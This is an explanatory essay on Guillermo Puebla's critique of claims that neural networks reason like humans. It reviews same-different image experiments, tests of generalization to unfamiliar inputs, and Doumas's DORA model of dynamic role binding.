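# Guillermo Puebla on claims of human-like cognition in neural networks

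## Puebla's argument and the ideas it rests on

Guillermo Puebla is a Chilean cognitive scientist who studies relational reasoning, which is thinking about how things relate to one another (which is larger, which is the same as which) rather than what each is like by itself. He compares people with artificial neural networks, the computer systems behind most current AI, which learn from examples. He and his co-authors argue that researchers credit these networks with human-like reasoning too easily. A network can answer well on inputs like those it was trained on, then fail when the same question uses unfamiliar shapes or words. They think such a network has not learned the relation and probably needs a way of representing relations that works more like the symbols of algebra.

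Puebla took his first degree in psychology at the Universidad de Tarapacá in Arica in 2008 and a master's at the University of Queensland in 2015. According to his website, he worked with Alex Doumas and Andrea Martin for his doctorate at Edinburgh (2022) and with Jeffrey Bowers as a postdoctoral researcher at Bristol. He then spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, and he has been an assistant professor at the Universidad de Tarapacá since 2024. His curriculum vitae, updated in February 2026, also covers separate work on how causal knowledge affects how people categorize things, and cites a 2025 report in *Science* on Centaur, an AI model whose makers claim it simulates the human mind.

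Puebla and Bowers have written four papers together on whether vision networks can tell "same" from "different". They expanded a conference paper, *Can Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Same-Different Relations?* (2021), into *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* (2022), then wrote *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023) and *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Puebla did the analysis, the programming and the first draft for the 2024 paper. He also wrote *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization* (2022) with Doumas (the first author), Martin and John Hummel, a psychologist at the University of Illinois. Bowers is the first author of three 2023 papers that Puebla and Hummel co-wrote: *Deep problems with neural network models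 of human vision*, the reply to its commentators, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, and a paper about testing such models severely. Puebla lists no paper that he wrote alone, so his individual views have to come from interviews.

### Relations, roles and fillers

A relation holds between things regardless of what they look like. "Larger than" can hold between a horse and a dog, or between a planet and its moon. It has two roles, the larger thing and the smaller thing, and the objects that occupy these roles are its fillers. A dog fills the larger role when compared with a cat and the smaller role when compared with a horse, although the dog itself has not changed. To move from the first comparison to the second, an observer has to break the mental link between "dog" and "larger thing" and form one between "dog" and "smaller thing". Cognitive scientists call this temporary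 linking dynamic binding.

Puebla, Martin and Doumas (2019), in *The relational processing limits of classic and contemporary neural network models*, set two requirements for a representation that can do this. At least part of a role's meaning must stay the same whichever object fills the role, and the system must be able to assign and reassign fillers while it runs. A representation that meets both requirements is symbol-like, or structured. It keeps roles and fillers separate and can recombine them freely, much as the formula x > y accepts any two numbers.

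Doumas and colleagues distinguish the content of a relation from its form, and their reasons for requiring both also apply to "larger than". Suppose a network has a unit that becomes active whenever one thing in view is larger than another. That unit represents the content of the relation but not which thing is larger. Activating the units for "dog" and "cat" alongside it does not help, because the same units would be active whether the dog or the cat were larger.

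One approach is to give each combination its own unit, such as one for dog-as-larger-thing and another for dog-as-smaller-thing. The Story Gestalt model, a 1992 network for understanding stories that Puebla and colleagues tested, takes its input in this form, with one unit for Albert as the agent of an action and a different one for Albert as the recipient. But nothing in this input shows that both units represent the same person, and a new character has no unit until somebody adds one. Doumas and colleagues want a separate signal, independent of how active the units are, to mark which filler goes with which role. In their own model, DORA, the timing of the units' activity provides this signal.

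A connectionist account explains thought by networks of simple units that learn from examples, with no symbolic machinery built in. A typical unit takes the activity x₁, …, xₙ arriving from other units, multiplies each value by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A network learns by adjusting its weights. Today's deep neural networks are much larger systems of the same general kind. If one of them reliably picks out the larger of two things, its weights encode the relation "larger than", and nobody has to have put it there as a symbol.

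According to Puebla and colleagues, connectionists have concluded from such successes that if a network without symbols performs a relational task, the task does not strictly require symbols, and symbols may also be a poor description of what goes on in human minds. This reasoning depends heavily on what counts as performing the task.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Suppose an engineer trains a network to decide which of two circles is larger, using thousands of images of circles drawn in thin black outline. The training distribution is the range of images that this drawing procedure can produce. The engineer then tests the network on new images from the same procedure, with sizes and positions that weren't in the training images, and it gets nearly all of them right.

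Next the engineer fills the circles in with black. The rule is the same, and a person would hardly notice a change in the task. But the network may have learned to compare how much white the two outlines enclose, which works perfectly on outlines and is useless on black discs, since they enclose no white. Getting the discs right would be out-of-distribution generalization, which is correct performance on inputs that are generated differently from the training examples but call for the same rule.

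Passing this one test would not show that a network has the relation "larger than" either. A network that only compares the amount of black on each side gets both the outlines and the discs right, but fails on a small disc beside a large thin ring. Testing for the relation therefore requires changing the appearance of the images in several unrelated ways. Puebla and Bowers do this with the relation "same as", using nine new sets of images in 2021 and thirteen in both 2022 and 2024. One of the sets replaces outlines with filled shapes.

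### The dispute since 1988

The debate over whether networks can represent structure is much older than these tests. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that the dog is larger than the cat can also think that the cat is larger than the dog. This is to be expected if thoughts consist of symbols, because both thoughts are made of the same parts. Connectionist networks do not operate on structured symbols, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that they are the wrong kind of theory of the mind, except perhaps as an account of the hardware on which a symbol system runs. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, put the challenge as a dilemma in which connectionism is inadequate if it cannot explain systematicity, and no alternative to symbols if it does so by implementing a language-like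 symbol system. Connectionists replied that networks could have structure and could learn it. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that there had already been numerous attempts to put structured representations into networks. More models followed, though *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether they met the challenge. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, gave a modern version of the connectionist answer using equality, perhaps the simplest relation.

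Puebla's collaborators agree with Fodor and Pylyshyn that structure is needed, but they don't reject networks. In *Relational Reasoning in a Neurally Plausible Cognitive Architecture*, Hummel and Holyoak describe LISA, a network that represents objects and relations as patterns of activity and binds them together through synchronized firing. This amounts to willingly accepting the second half of McLaughlin's dilemma. The collaborators also accept that structure can be learned, since DORA is meant to learn it from unstructured inputs, but they doubt that ordinary networks with ordinary training learn it.

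### The argument in five steps

Puebla and his co-authors make their case across several papers. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. People who grasp a relation apply it to new objects, whatever those objects look like.
2. A system that deserves credit for having learned the relation should do the same.
3. Standard networks often succeed only on inputs that resemble their training data.
4. The likely reason is that they do not represent roles and fillers separately and bind them dynamically.
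5. So success on familiar kinds of input does not support a claim of human-like cognition.

Puebla's argument starts from an empirical claim about people, which he put this way to Quanta Magazine in *Same or Different?* (2021): "Once you grasp a relation, you can apply it to whatever comes to ..." Doumas and colleagues give the example of a student who needs 70% to pass a course and knows, with no further teaching, that 69% and 68% are failing grades. Puebla and Bowers did not test people on their own sets of images. They relied on earlier work in which most people solved problems of this sort after a few examples. It would be surprising if people had trouble with filled shapes, but how well they do on these particular images is assumed.

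Step 2 is a conceptual claim about what it means to have learned a relation, so no experiment could refute it. Puebla and Bowers acknowledged in 2022 that networks do solve the same-different task if "solving" it means handling new images from the same source as the training images. But they said the networks they tested do not solve it if that means having a representation of "same" and "different" that works beyond surface resemblance, as they take humans and chimpanzees to have. In 2023 they set a strict standard, writing that a model with an abstract representation of the two relations would be expected to have high accuracy across all the test sets. Someone could fairly ask why a network that passes most of the sets should get no credit, particularly since "human-like" can be a matter of degree.

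How well networks handle unfamiliar inputs has to be tested, and the answer can change with each new network. In the 2022 experiments, convolutional networks (a common design for images, which scans a picture for local features) did well on drawings close to their training data and much worse on others. However, in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) tested a network that had first learned from captioned pictures, and it generalized almost perfectly to all but two of the Puebla and Bowers image sets they used. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that convolutional designs that fail after conventional training succeed after meta-learning, which is training across many tasks that rewards generalizing from one to the next. Given these results, step 3 would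 be too strong without the word "often".

Other researchers had warned from the start against stating the claim too broadly. Christina Funke of the University of Tübingen agreed that the tested networks were not generalizing the concept, but told Quanta Magazine that one should be very careful about saying that deep convolutional networks in general cannot learn it. Adam Santoro of DeepMind said that networks can in principle approximate any function, and that researchers have to find the conditions under which they learn the desired one. In the same article, Puebla called it "very unlikely" that convolutional networks would solve the problem by themselves, a stronger claim than he made in his papers. He and Bowers limited their conclusion in the 2022 paper to current networks.

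Step 4 is also empirical, but it goes beyond the test scores by explaining the failures, and its wording has changed from paper to paper. Puebla and colleagues made the firmest claim in the earliest paper, arguing in 2019 that the failures of two language networks "are due to the fact that they cannot perform dynamic binding". In 2021 Puebla and Bowers wrote only that dynamic representations of relations and objects "might be necessary". The 2022 paper includes the claim that "some sort of symbolic machinery may be necessary" and, in its conclusion, the slightly stronger claim that fundamental work on dynamic binding "seems necessary". In 2024 Puebla and Bowers thought it "likely" that networks will need mechanisms to form independent representations of objects and relations and to combine them flexibly. They also wrote that how to build such binding into deep learning is an open question.

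The evidence justifies this caution. Puebla and Bowers ruled out one simpler remedy in 2022, when they fed the two objects to a network through separate channels and it still failed to generalize fully. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the networks fail because they lack roles. But neither the 2022 nor the 2024 experiments showed a network with working dynamic binding succeeding where the others failed, so they don't establish that adding roles would solve the problem. Doumas and colleagues make a stronger claim, that understanding a domain consists of having structured representations of it, but that is a theory of human thought and needs other evidence to support it.

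Step 5 concludes that if a network can reach a high score either by learning the relation or by exploiting some regularity in the drawings, the score cannot show which it did. So in 2024 Puebla and Bowers called for tests on unfamiliar stimuli, across several tasks, before anyone claims that a network has human-like relational reasoning. In 2023 Bowers, Puebla, Hummel and their co-authors had complained of "far too strong claims" about networks as models of human object recognition.

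None of this depends on the explanation in step 4. If an ordinary network with no built-in roles or binding passed every test of this kind, the case for symbol-like machinery would be much weaker. Networks would still need to be tested on unfamiliar inputs, because passing those tests would be the reason to believe that the network had learned the relation.

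## Generalization to new kinds of input as the test of having learned a relation

The same-different experiments start from a collection of 23 picture puzzles called the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test. Each image in the first puzzle contains two random closed outlines in black on white, and the task is to decide whether they are identical apart from their position. In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (2018), Matthew Ricci, Junkyung Kim and Thomas Serre reported that same-different puzzles were especially hard for convolutional networks. According to Quanta Magazine, their networks reached at most 75% accuracy on new images, and did worse when the researchers made the shapes larger or moved them further apart.

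Two groups soon got much better results. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, used ResNet-50, a convolutional network that had already learned to classify photographs. It has 50 layers, whereas Ricci's group had used at most six. With 28,000 training images, ResNet-50 reached high accuracy on all the puzzles. Messina, Amato and colleagues (2021), in *Solving the Same-Different Task with Convolutional Neural Networks*, got several recent designs to solve the same-different puzzles, though older networks still struggled.

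In both cases, however, the same program drew the training and test images. The new outlines had the same line thickness and colour as the old ones and curved similarly, so a network could have relied on any regularity in that style of drawing.

Ricci's group had suggested that reasoning about sameness needs feedback mechanisms such as attention or working memory. Funke's group aimed to cast doubt on that suggestion, which takes only one success without such mechanisms, and not to show that networks grasp sameness. They warned that their result might not hold for other sets of images. In a separate experiment in the same paper, they tested a network on altered images. ResNet-50 told closed outlines from open ones with 99.95% accuracy, but it stayed accurate on only some of 15 altered versions, and certain changes to the width or colour of the lines brought it close to chance. People scored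 88% on the original kind of image and 91% when the lines were white instead of black. Funke and colleagues took this to suggest that the network solves the task differently from people, but added that it is as hard to prove that the network lacks the concept as to prove that it has it.

### Six simulations

In 2022, Puebla and Bowers applied the same kind of test to same-different judgments. They trained networks on 28,000 images from the first puzzle, then tested them on 5,600 images from that original set and 5,600 from each of nine new sets that keep the rule but change the drawings. They trained ten copies of each network because two copies of the same design can behave differently after training.

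For each image, a network outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the shapes are the same. Accuracy depends on the cut-off above which this counts as the answer "same", and the best cut-off may differ between image sets. Puebla and Bowers therefore used a measure called AUC (area under the curve), which takes every possible cut-off into account. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen "same" image gets a higher number than a randomly chosen "different" image:

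AUC = P(output for a "same" image > output for a "different" image)

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a network outputs 0.9 for every "same" image and 0.8 for every "different" image. With a cut-off of 0.5 it would classify every image as "same" and be right only half the time, but its AUC would be 1. Puebla and Bowers called AUCs of at least 0.9 outstanding, those from 0.8 to 0.9 excellent, those from 0.7 to 0.8 acceptable and lower ones poor.

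In the first simulation, every network scored above 0.9 on new images from the original puzzle. The table shows how the best version of ResNet-50 and a relation network did on the nine new sets. The relation network compares every pair of locations in an image, and its makers built it for relational reasoning.

| Image set | What the shapes look like | ResNet-50 | Relation network |
|---|---|---|---|
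| Irregular | Irregular polygons | Excellent or better | Excellent or better |
| Regular | Regular polygons | Excellent or better | Excellent or better |
| Open | Polygons with a gap in the outline | Excellent or better | Excellent or better |
| Wider line | Outlines two pixels thick instead of one | Acceptable | Excellent or better |
| Scrambled | "Different" pairs show a polygon and a broken-up copy of it | Acceptable | Excellent or better |
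| Random colour | Outlines in a random colour | Poor | Poor |
| Filled | Solid black shapes | Poor | Acceptable |
| Lines | Bent lines; "different" pairs are mirror images | Poor | Poor |
| Arrows | Arrows; "different" pairs have heads pointing differently | Poor | Poor |

The networks did best on the test sets that looked most like the training images. ResNets with 18 to 152 layers showed the same overall pattern, so adding layers was not enough. Colour does not affect whether two shapes match, so a network that had learned to compare shapes should not have done so badly when the outlines changed colour.

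Black outlines alone may have been too little to learn from, so in the second simulation Puebla and Bowers trained the networks on nine of the ten sets and tested them on the one left out. The scores improved, and the relation network's were excellent or better on every set except Lines and Arrows. All the networks did poorly on Lines.

In the third simulation, the networks saw the unfamiliar drawings but were not told which pairs matched. They learned same-different from the original images only, but on all ten sets they also learned to judge whether the lower shape was to the left or right of the upper one. This helped too, though every network still had trouble with Arrows. Learning to identify which set an image came from helped less. The fourth simulation combined the left-right task with same-different training on all the sets but one, and the networks still did poorly on Lines.

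In the fifth simulation, which includes the most informative control, Puebla and Bowers trained the networks on both the same-different and relative-position tasks with all ten sets. They then tested them on four sets that were new to them in both tasks: rectangles, straight lines, pairs of connected squares and pairs of connected circles. The networks' relative-position scores were almost perfect on all four. On the same images, their same-different scores were acceptable for rectangles and poor for the rest.

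So the networks had not failed simply because they couldn't locate objects in an unfamiliar drawing. The control does not rule out every perceptual explanation, because judging left and right requires only the objects' rough positions, whereas two of the rectangles might differ by just four pixels in height or width. But the networks had learned to separate matching from mismatched pairs in Lines, and the connected squares are the shapes from Lines with one horizontal stroke added. With the extra stroke, the networks tended to classify mismatched pairs as "same", which looks much more like dependence on a familiar shape than a general inability to detect detail.

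In the sixth simulation, Puebla and Bowers gave the network the two objects through separate channels, so it no longer had to pick them out of the image. After training on irregular polygons alone, it still did poorly on Scrambled and Lines. With the richer training, its score on connected squares rose from poor to excellent, so separating the objects helps.

*MindSet* (2024) also assumes that people would pass. It is a toolbox for testing vision networks and reuses the original puzzle and the nine new sets. To compare people and networks fairly on Lines or Arrows, researchers would need to show people the same examples as the networks and measure their answers.

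### Networks that separate objects

If finding the objects is part of the difficulty, networks designed to find them should generalize better. Puebla and Bowers tested several such networks in a short 2023 paper, and none did well on every image set. In their 2024 paper, they compared ResNet-50 with six networks they counted as object-centric, including a transformer not designed to separate objects. They trained each network on four tasks using the original kind of shape, then tested it on 13 unfamiliar image sets.

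In match-to-sample, the network has to find which of two shapes matches a third. In same-different, it has to decide whether two shapes are the same. The other two tasks concern relations between relations. In second-order same-different, the network gets two pairs and has to decide whether both show the same relation, so two matching pairs count as the same, as do two mismatched pairs. In relational match-to-sample, it has to choose which of two pairs shows the same relation as a third pair. Fewer animal species pass relational match-to-sample than the first two tasks, and children learn to do it later.

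| Task | ResNet-50, average on unfamiliar sets | Best of the six other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Match-to-sample | 65.1% | 86.4% (OCRA) |
| Same-different | 68.9% | 79.8% (GAMR) |
| Second-order same-different | 66.3% | 72.3% (GAMR) |
| Relational match-to-sample | 62.6% | 70.7% (CLIP transformer) |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. OCRA processes an image through a moving window, GAMR stores the objects it attends to in a memory, and the CLIP transformer learned from captioned pictures. Smithsonian magazine's *Computers Are Getting Much Better at Image Recognition* cited the 86.4% and 65.1% figures as a sign of progress. The figures are correct, but they compare the best of six networks with ResNet-50 on the easiest task. Even on that task, OCRA reached high accuracy on only six of the 13 sets.

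The networks performed much worse on relations between relations. Two of the six stayed at chance on both tasks, even with the kind of image they had trained on, and OCRA reached only 75.8% and 63.4%. These networks failed to learn the tasks, so their results are not evidence about generalization. GAMR and the CLIP transformer provide better evidence because they learned the tasks and then lost much of their accuracy when the shapes changed.

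Puebla and Bowers also estimated which parts of each image influenced the answers. Most of the networks designed to separate objects relied mainly on the shapes and largely ignored the background, even when they answered badly. It seems a network can find the right objects and still fail to compare them in a general way, as Puebla and Bowers would expect if it lacks dynamic binding.

Even a perfect score on unfamiliar images can mislead. Puebla and Bowers also tested the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), which takes in two objects as separate pictures. When they centred each object in its picture, ESBN generalized perfectly to all their unfamiliar sets. When they moved the objects off centre, it couldn't learn the task at all. They then gave the version trained on centred objects pairs of random noise images, and changing a single pixel switched its answer from a confident "same" to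 a confident "different". ESBN had been comparing whole pictures to see if they were identical, which doesn't require representing an object's shape.

### A transformer that passed most of the sets

The strongest challenge from the standard approach to training comes from *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. Tartaglini and colleagues started with a vision transformer, a network that can compare any two patches of an image from its first layers. It had already learned from 400 million captioned images through a method called CLIP. They then trained it on 6,400 images of squiggles like those in the original puzzle.

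The transformer scored 97.7% on handwritten characters, 99.1% on coloured and textured shapes and 96.7% on photographs of objects. It scored between 80% and 90% on realistic scenes of three-dimensional objects, where two copies of one object can differ in rotation and lighting. These are median scores, and one of the five training runs did substantially worse. The transformer was perfect or nearly perfect on all nine sets from Puebla and Bowers's first simulation except Lines and Arrows.

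Puebla and Bowers then tested a CLIP transformer themselves and found that it did poorly on seven of their 13 sets in the same-different task. They said this cast serious doubt on the claim of generalizable relations. The two groups' results are closer than that suggests. Tartaglini and colleagues first left out rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles, which were among the hardest sets. A later version of their paper includes all four, and the transformer did badly on most of them and only moderately well on connected circles. Counting Lines and Arrows, their transformer was weak on six of the 13 sets, compared with seven in Puebla and Bowers's test.

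Differences in method could easily account for the rest. Tartaglini and colleagues thickened the outlines to three pixels and kept every training object the same size, while Puebla and Bowers used 28,000 images with the original drawing method. The two groups also chose their training settings differently. Tartaglini and colleagues scored these sets by AUC, but in the 2024 paper Puebla and Bowers used accuracy, which can be low when a network's cut-off is badly placed, even if it ranks the images correctly. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

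The groups disagree more about what the failures mean. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the transformer did learn a relation, but a loose one. It answered "same" for nearly every image in the four further sets, but on three of them its output was higher on average for pairs that matched, so it was detecting some of the difference. The "different" shapes in the sets it failed also tend to resemble each other more than the squiggles do, so a cut-off learned from squiggles would count them as "same".

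Mirror images are a second source of error. In Lines, connected squares and connected circles, the "different" shapes are reflections of each other. When Tartaglini and colleagues made "different" pairs by reflecting handwritten characters, the transformer's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 51.6%. In its training, each squiggle was paired with either an exact copy or an unrelated squiggle, so a person given only those examples might also be unsure whether a reflection counts as different.

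This is a good defence against the charge that the transformer learned no relation at all, but a weaker defence of the claim that it learned sameness, because a network that classifies items as the same whenever they are similar enough is detecting similarity. Puebla and Bowers also trained the transformer on a mixture that included Lines and Arrows, where it had to classify reflected lines as different, and it still did badly on the four further sets in the same-different task. But training stopped after a single pass through the images, because the transformer had already reached the target accuracy, so it may have had little chance to learn a stricter criterion.

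### Meta-learning and Puebla's prediction

Max Gupta and colleagues, in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, kept to simple convolutional networks and changed how they learn. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training examples. Meta-learning looks for starting weights from which a small adjustment works well on other examples. If θ stands for the starting weights and Lₜ for the error on one kind of image t, the method takes a step of size α that reduces this error:

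φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

It then chooses θ to minimize the total error of the adjusted weights φₜ across all the kinds of image. The network adjusts its weights using four to ten labelled images and then has to label three others of the same kind, so what it learns from the first group helps only if it carries over to the second.

With ordinary training, these networks mostly performed at chance, even on familiar kinds of image. With meta-learning, a six-layer network scored about 95% on most of the sets when Gupta and colleagues held them out of training one at a time. It did less well on Arrows, Lines and Scrambled, but still better than the ResNets in the 2022 paper. Ordinary training used the same network and data, so the improvement must come from meta-learning.

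However, this test was easier than the one in Puebla and Bowers's first simulation. The network had trained on nine kinds of image, as in Puebla and Bowers's second simulation, where the relation network also did well on most held-out sets. The method also appears to have let the network adjust to a few labelled examples of the held-out kind before answering, whereas Puebla and Bowers gave their networks none. This is a reasonable way to test learning, since people often get a few examples too, but it does not show that the network could apply the relation to a new kind of shape without examples. Gupta and colleagues also did not use the four further sets.

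These results bear on the "very unlikely" prediction that Puebla gave Quanta Magazine in June 2021. He allowed that convolutional networks could contribute to a solution if combined with some other mechanism. According to the article, he and Chaz Firestone, who studies visual cognition at Johns Hopkins University, also thought that neither more data nor cleverer training could make up for what these networks lack. He had published little evidence by then. He and Bowers had a conference paper on four networks, and they posted the first version of the six-simulation study that September.

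The statement was too confident as a prediction. Gupta and colleagues got a large improvement by changing only the training. More data also helps. Tartaglini and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on CLIP's captioned images and trained it on handwritten characters. It averaged 88.9% on three other kinds of image, compared with about 64% for a ResNet-50 pretrained on a smaller collection of labelled photographs. Funke and Santoro were right to warn that the failures of particular networks under particular training could not show what convolutional networks in general are unable to learn.

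Puebla's prediction does hold by his own strict standard, which counts the problem as solved only if a network is highly accurate on every set. None of the convolutional networks in these studies has met that standard. The obvious next test is whether a meta-trained network still generalizes to the four further sets when it has no labelled examples to adjust to.

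## Whether relational reasoning needs symbol-like representations

The same-different tests show where networks fail but give little direct evidence about why. In step 4 of the argument, Puebla and his co-authors say the networks fail because they lack separate roles and fillers that can be bound dynamically. An example with four units shows what this binding would add.

### Three ways to code "larger than"

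Let the units stand for "circle", "square", "larger" and "smaller", in that order, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive. The code for "circle" is then (1, 0, 0, 0) and the code for "larger" is (0, 0, 1, 0). The simplest way to represent a circle that is larger than a square is to add the codes for both objects and both roles:

circle + larger + square + smaller = (1, 1, 1, 1)

If the square is larger, the same four codes go into the sum and the result is the same, so no later stage of the network can determine which shape was larger.

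Fixed slots remove the ambiguity. Suppose the first two numbers now describe the larger object and the last two describe the smaller one, each pair in the order circle, square. The two situations get different codes, but learning becomes harder. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to the activity arriving through it:

Δwᵢ = η · e · xᵢ

Here η is the step size, e is the error signal and xᵢ is the input. Suppose a network has to learn that circles roll, and every circle in its training is the larger object. The input for "circle in the smaller slot" is always 0, so its weight stays at its random starting value. The network learns that larger circles roll but nothing about smaller ones. Many modern designs prevent this by making the slots share weights.

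Dynamic binding goes back to the original four units and spreads their activity over two moments.

| Code | Circle larger than square | Square larger than circle |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Fixed slots | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Dynamic binding | (1, 0, 1, 0), then (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0), then (1, 0, 0, 1) |

With dynamic binding, every unit is active once in each situation, and only the timing shows which shape has which role. The same unit represents the circle in either role, so whatever the network learns about circles applies in both roles. Other signals are possible, but Doumas and colleagues chose timing because it is convenient and plausible for real neurons.

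### How DORA learns a relation

DORA, their model, has to find roles in pictures without anyone labelling them. A separate program first picks out each closed outline on a screen as an object and records its size, position and colour. For any two objects, the difference between their values a and b on a dimension such as height shows how they compare:

E = Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

E is positive if the first object has more of the quantity, negative if it has less and zero if they are equal. A small circuit uses E to attach features meaning "more", "less" or "same" to the objects. At this stage, a ball that is higher than a paddle has the features "more" and "height", but they are mixed up with its colour and exact position.

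DORA separates the role from the object by comparing examples. It might match the ball on one screen with the paddle on another, when both are higher than something else. Features they share receive about twice as much input as features only one of them has. A new unit then forms its strongest connections to the most active features. After many comparisons, the unit responds to "higher than something" and hardly at all to colour or exact position. Since a higher object always comes with a lower one, DORA also learns to link those two roles into the relation "above".

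To represent the ball above the paddle, DORA activates "higher", "ball", "lower" and "paddle" in quick succession. The units inhibit one another, so they fire one at a time, and DORA binds each object to its role by activating the two close together in time. For the paddle above the ball, the same units fire in a different order. In a test with 150 displays of simple shapes, DORA learned all 15 relations available to it, such as "wider" and "same height", within 1,000 learning trials and without feedback.

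### From Breakout to Pong

One test of DORA uses two video games. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle left and right along the bottom of the screen to hit a ball at bricks. In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down at the side of the screen to hit the ball past an opponent.

DORA learned its relations from the screens of 250 Breakout games played at random. It then played 1,000 more games with a standard method of learning from rewards, and learned rules such as "if the ball is to the right of the paddle, move right". It represents moving right as a relation in which the paddle's new position is to the right of its old one. When DORA plays Pong, it represents moving up as a new position above the old one. Both relations mean "more" along some dimension, so DORA maps "up" onto "right". It then copies the part of the rule that has no counterpart in Pong yet, which gives "if the ball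 is above the paddle, move up".

Doumas and colleagues compared DORA with four networks that have no such representations. All five systems played Breakout well before they tried Pong.

| System | Training games of Breakout | Pong with no further training |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | 1,250 | Good from the first game |
| Deep Q-network (learns from rewards) | 31,003 | Score of zero |
| Deep Q-network with DORA's object finder | 20,739 | Score of zero |
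| Graph network with DORA's object finder | 10,000 | Score of zero |
| Network trained on correct moves, with DORA's object finder | 4,002 | Score of zero |

When DORA learned its relations from 300 pictures of three-dimensional shapes instead of from the game, it needed only 800 games to learn Breakout and again transferred to Pong. In an earlier version of the work, *Relation learning in a neurocomputational architecture supports cross-domain transfer*, Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2019) had two human novices play 300 games of Breakout each, and both also carried their skill over to Pong.

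The comparison is less even than the table suggests. Doumas and colleagues built in dynamic binding, the object finder and the circuit for "more", "less" and "same". They also specified which relations matter in Breakout, and they acknowledge that the problem of choosing the relevant ones from a large set is still unsolved. Describing moves as relations gave DORA a link between "right" and "up", whereas the other networks had a separate output for each move. The network trained on correct moves received horizontal and vertical positions through separate inputs, and only the horizontal ones mattered in Breakout. Like the network with fixed slots, it had no way to carry over what it had learned. Its score of zero is therefore unsurprising and doesn't show that it failed because it lacked binding in particular.

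Doumas and colleagues also report that the other networks forgot Breakout after learning Pong, while DORA did not. But they trained only the other networks on Pong. DORA played it with its learning switched off, so no new learning could overwrite its Breakout skill.

Another experiment isolates binding better. DORA's units take turns firing because of inhibition, which Doumas and colleagues reduced to a tenth of its normal strength. When they did this from the start, DORA learned no useful roles and still played Breakout poorly after 20,000 games. When they did it after DORA had learned Breakout, DORA failed to transfer to Pong. This is good evidence that DORA's transfer depends on binding, but weaker evidence about other networks, since almost any system will stop working if its central mechanism is disabled.

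DORA is itself a neural network, so the dispute is about whether a network needs this kind of structure.

### Stories with unexpected fillers

Puebla's earliest published evidence for step 4 comes from work on language. With Martin and Doumas, he trained two networks on artificial stories generated from five scripts. In the restaurant script, two people go to a restaurant, and one of them orders, pays and tips the waiter. Given the cue "tipped", each network had to produce the full statement, such as "Anne tipped waiter big". One network, the Story Gestalt model, builds up a single pattern of activity for the whole story. The other, a sequence-to-sequence model of the kind behind Google's translation system, processes the story word by word and uses attention, which lets it weight some parts of the input more than others.

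In one test, Puebla and colleagues used characters who had appeared in other kinds of story but never in a restaurant. The Story Gestalt model almost always replaced them with characters from the restaurant stories it was trained on, so a story about Lois might produce an answer about Barbara. The sequence-to-sequence network passed, scoring slightly higher than it did on ordinary stories. Puebla and colleagues thought attention was responsible. They also pointed out that the network's word codes came from a large body of text, so "Anne" and "Lois" already had similar codes.

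In the training stories, expensive restaurants were always far away and cheap ones were always near. Another test broke this rule by describing an expensive restaurant as near, and the networks had to state the distance. Both did poorly, often giving the answer that fit the old rule instead of the one in the story. The sequence-to-sequence network did worse than the older model on this test, and also when the statements came in random order. In the 2021 version of the study, Puebla and colleagues reported that each network fell below chance in at least one test.

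A network that bound "near" to the role of distance would have answered correctly. But the networks may have failed simply because training never rewarded them for using the stated distance, since the price predicted it in every restaurant story they had trained on. The claim that they "cannot perform dynamic binding" implies that they would fail to learn binding even from training that required it, but the results show only that they relied on the price.

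In *Learning to Perform Role-Filler Binding with Schematic Knowledge*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2019) gave four networks stories about a coffee shop and asked who or what filled a role, such as the poet. Each word was a random list of 50 numbers, so similar names could not help the networks. When training used only six fillers for each role, all four networks scored 0% on new fillers because they always answered with a word from training.

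Chen and colleagues then generated new fillers for every training story. Two of the networks learned to answer questions about all six roles, even with fillers they had never seen. Both had an external memory, a store separate from the network's main activity. A network without one learned only the role whose filler always came at the same place in the story, and the simplest network learned none. Chen and colleagues found that one of the successful networks tended to store each role's filler at particular memory locations and return there to answer, although they had not specified the roles for it.

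This is a strong reply to the claim that training cannot produce binding, but it doesn't answer all of Puebla's case. Both successful networks scored 100% when tested on fillers in roles those fillers had never had in training. But each role still had 750 possible fillers during training, so the networks had to use the story to identify the right one. Puebla's networks, by contrast, could infer the distance from the price without using the story. Also, no network in Chen and colleagues' study reliably handled stories told in a different order.

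### Learning relations without symbols

Geiger and colleagues' experiments on equality belong to the same tradition. They argued that earlier failures to learn equality depended on how researchers had coded the objects. With random or pretrained codes, ordinary networks learned to recognize equality between objects they had not been trained on. The four-unit example helps explain why. When objects are coded as patterns across the same units, a new object uses weights that training has already adjusted, whereas a new object with its own unit activates weights that training has never changed.

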